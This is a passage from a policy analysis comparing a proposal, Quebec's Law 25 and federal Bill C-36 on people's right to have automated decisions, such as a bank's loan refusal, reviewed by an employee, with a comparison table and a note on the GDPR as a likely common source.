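| Decisions covered | Any automated result that leaves a customer unhappy | Decisions made exclusively by automated processing | Decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, even if software only assists |
| What the person can do | Negotiate | Submit observations | Make written representations |
| The employee | Has power to change the result | Is in a position to review the decision | Is able to review the decision |
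| Advice on getting a different result | Yes, where possible | Not required | Not required |

Quebec's rule shares the proposal's central idea, that a person should reach an employee who can do something about the decision. But it also has the weakness Snyder Caron and Gupta identified in the word "solely", because a company may argue that a brief human check takes a decision outside the rule. Bill C-36 closes that gap, but neither the rule nor the bill requires a real exchange. Under the federal bill, Nadia could send the bank her invoices and an employee would have to be able to review the refusal, but nobody would have to discuss the evidence with her or tell her that a smaller loan would succeed. However, written comments are cheaper to handle than a conversation and may favour confident talkers less.

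Snyder Caron had also sent a report to Quebec's privacy regulator in March 2020, but there is no evidence that it shaped Law 25 or that the federal submission shaped Bill C-36. The GDPR provided for human intervention before either report existed and is a more likely common source.
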